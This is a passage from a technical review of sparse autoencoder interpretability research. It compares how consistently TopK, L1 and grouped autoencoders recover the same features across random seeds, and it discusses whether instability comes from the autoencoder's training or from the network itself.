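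On a layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the grouped method reconstructed activations about as well as TopK at equal sparsity. On Gemma2-2B, 97% of its features were alive, compared with 87% for TopK, and it had the best score on four of nine measures in the SAEBench benchmark. It was also slightly more consistent across seeds than TopK. About 0.37% of its features (roughly 240 of 66,000) had a close match in another run, meaning a cosine above 0.9, compared with 0.32% (roughly 210) for TopK. L1 autoencoders were more consistent than both by most criteria.

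### How far dictionaries from different seeds agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, made the first detailed comparison of dictionaries that differ only in their random start. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine of at least 0.7. Later studies compared only decoder directions and asked how often a feature reappears over several runs. All the results below are for TopK autoencoders:

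| Study | Network | Dictionary size | Criterion | Features that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Shared by two runs | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Shared by two runs | 30% |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Present in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 64 | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | Present in both other runs | 64% |
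| Lim and colleagues, k = 256 | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | Present in both other runs | 3% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, but in each study a larger k made features less stable. At k = 256, the number of active features is half the dimension of the activations (512), so the code is barely sparse. Longer training improves stability up to a point. In the GPT-2 study, the share of features that reappeared in at most 5% of runs levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. L1 autoencoders had almost no such features, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

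Training more dictionaries finds more features, though with diminishing returns. Across nine runs, Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear interpretations, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a clear interpretation does not guarantee that a feature will recur.

Unstable features matter less on average. In GPT-2, they fired less than half as often as stable ones and were more likely to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

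*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* attributes part of the instability to runs learning different but equivalent sets of features. In a synthetic test, 80 true features pointed in generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Runs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but a learned feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each run learns one of them. In GPT-2, the unstable features of different runs also occupied similar subspaces, though this doesn't show that every unstable feature has the same cause.

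Lim and colleagues found that features with many close neighbors in the dictionary were the most stable. They had expected these features to be the least stable, since a crowded region seems to leave more choice. Crowding alone predicted stability with a ranking score of 0.82 (chance is 0.5), while firing frequency scored 0.61. A stable feature and its counterpart fired on nearly the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so the matches were not just accidental neighbors.

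All three studies gave every run the same data in the same order. Agreement could be lower if the order also varied.

### The autoencoder or the network?

In each of these comparisons, all the dictionaries were trained on the same frozen network. Their disagreement therefore comes from the autoencoders' training and does not show that the network learned different features. Dead features may likewise reflect how the autoencoder was trained rather than what the network learned, since changing only the preprocessing revealed more concepts in the same ESM3 activations.

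Stability can still provide some evidence about the network. When the GPT-2 study replaced the trained model with a randomly initialized one, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic explanations of the features could still score well. Recurring features therefore depend on structure the network learned in training. But recurrence doesn't show that the network uses a feature, and it doesn't rule out incidental polysemanticity in the network's own neurons.

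Differences between the dictionaries of two networks can come from the networks or from the training of the dictionaries. If two Llama models trained from different seeds shared 30% of their dictionary features, their dictionaries would overlap as much as two dictionaries trained on a single model. Researchers need to train several dictionaries per network to measure this baseline, and only an overlap below it would suggest that the networks themselves differ.
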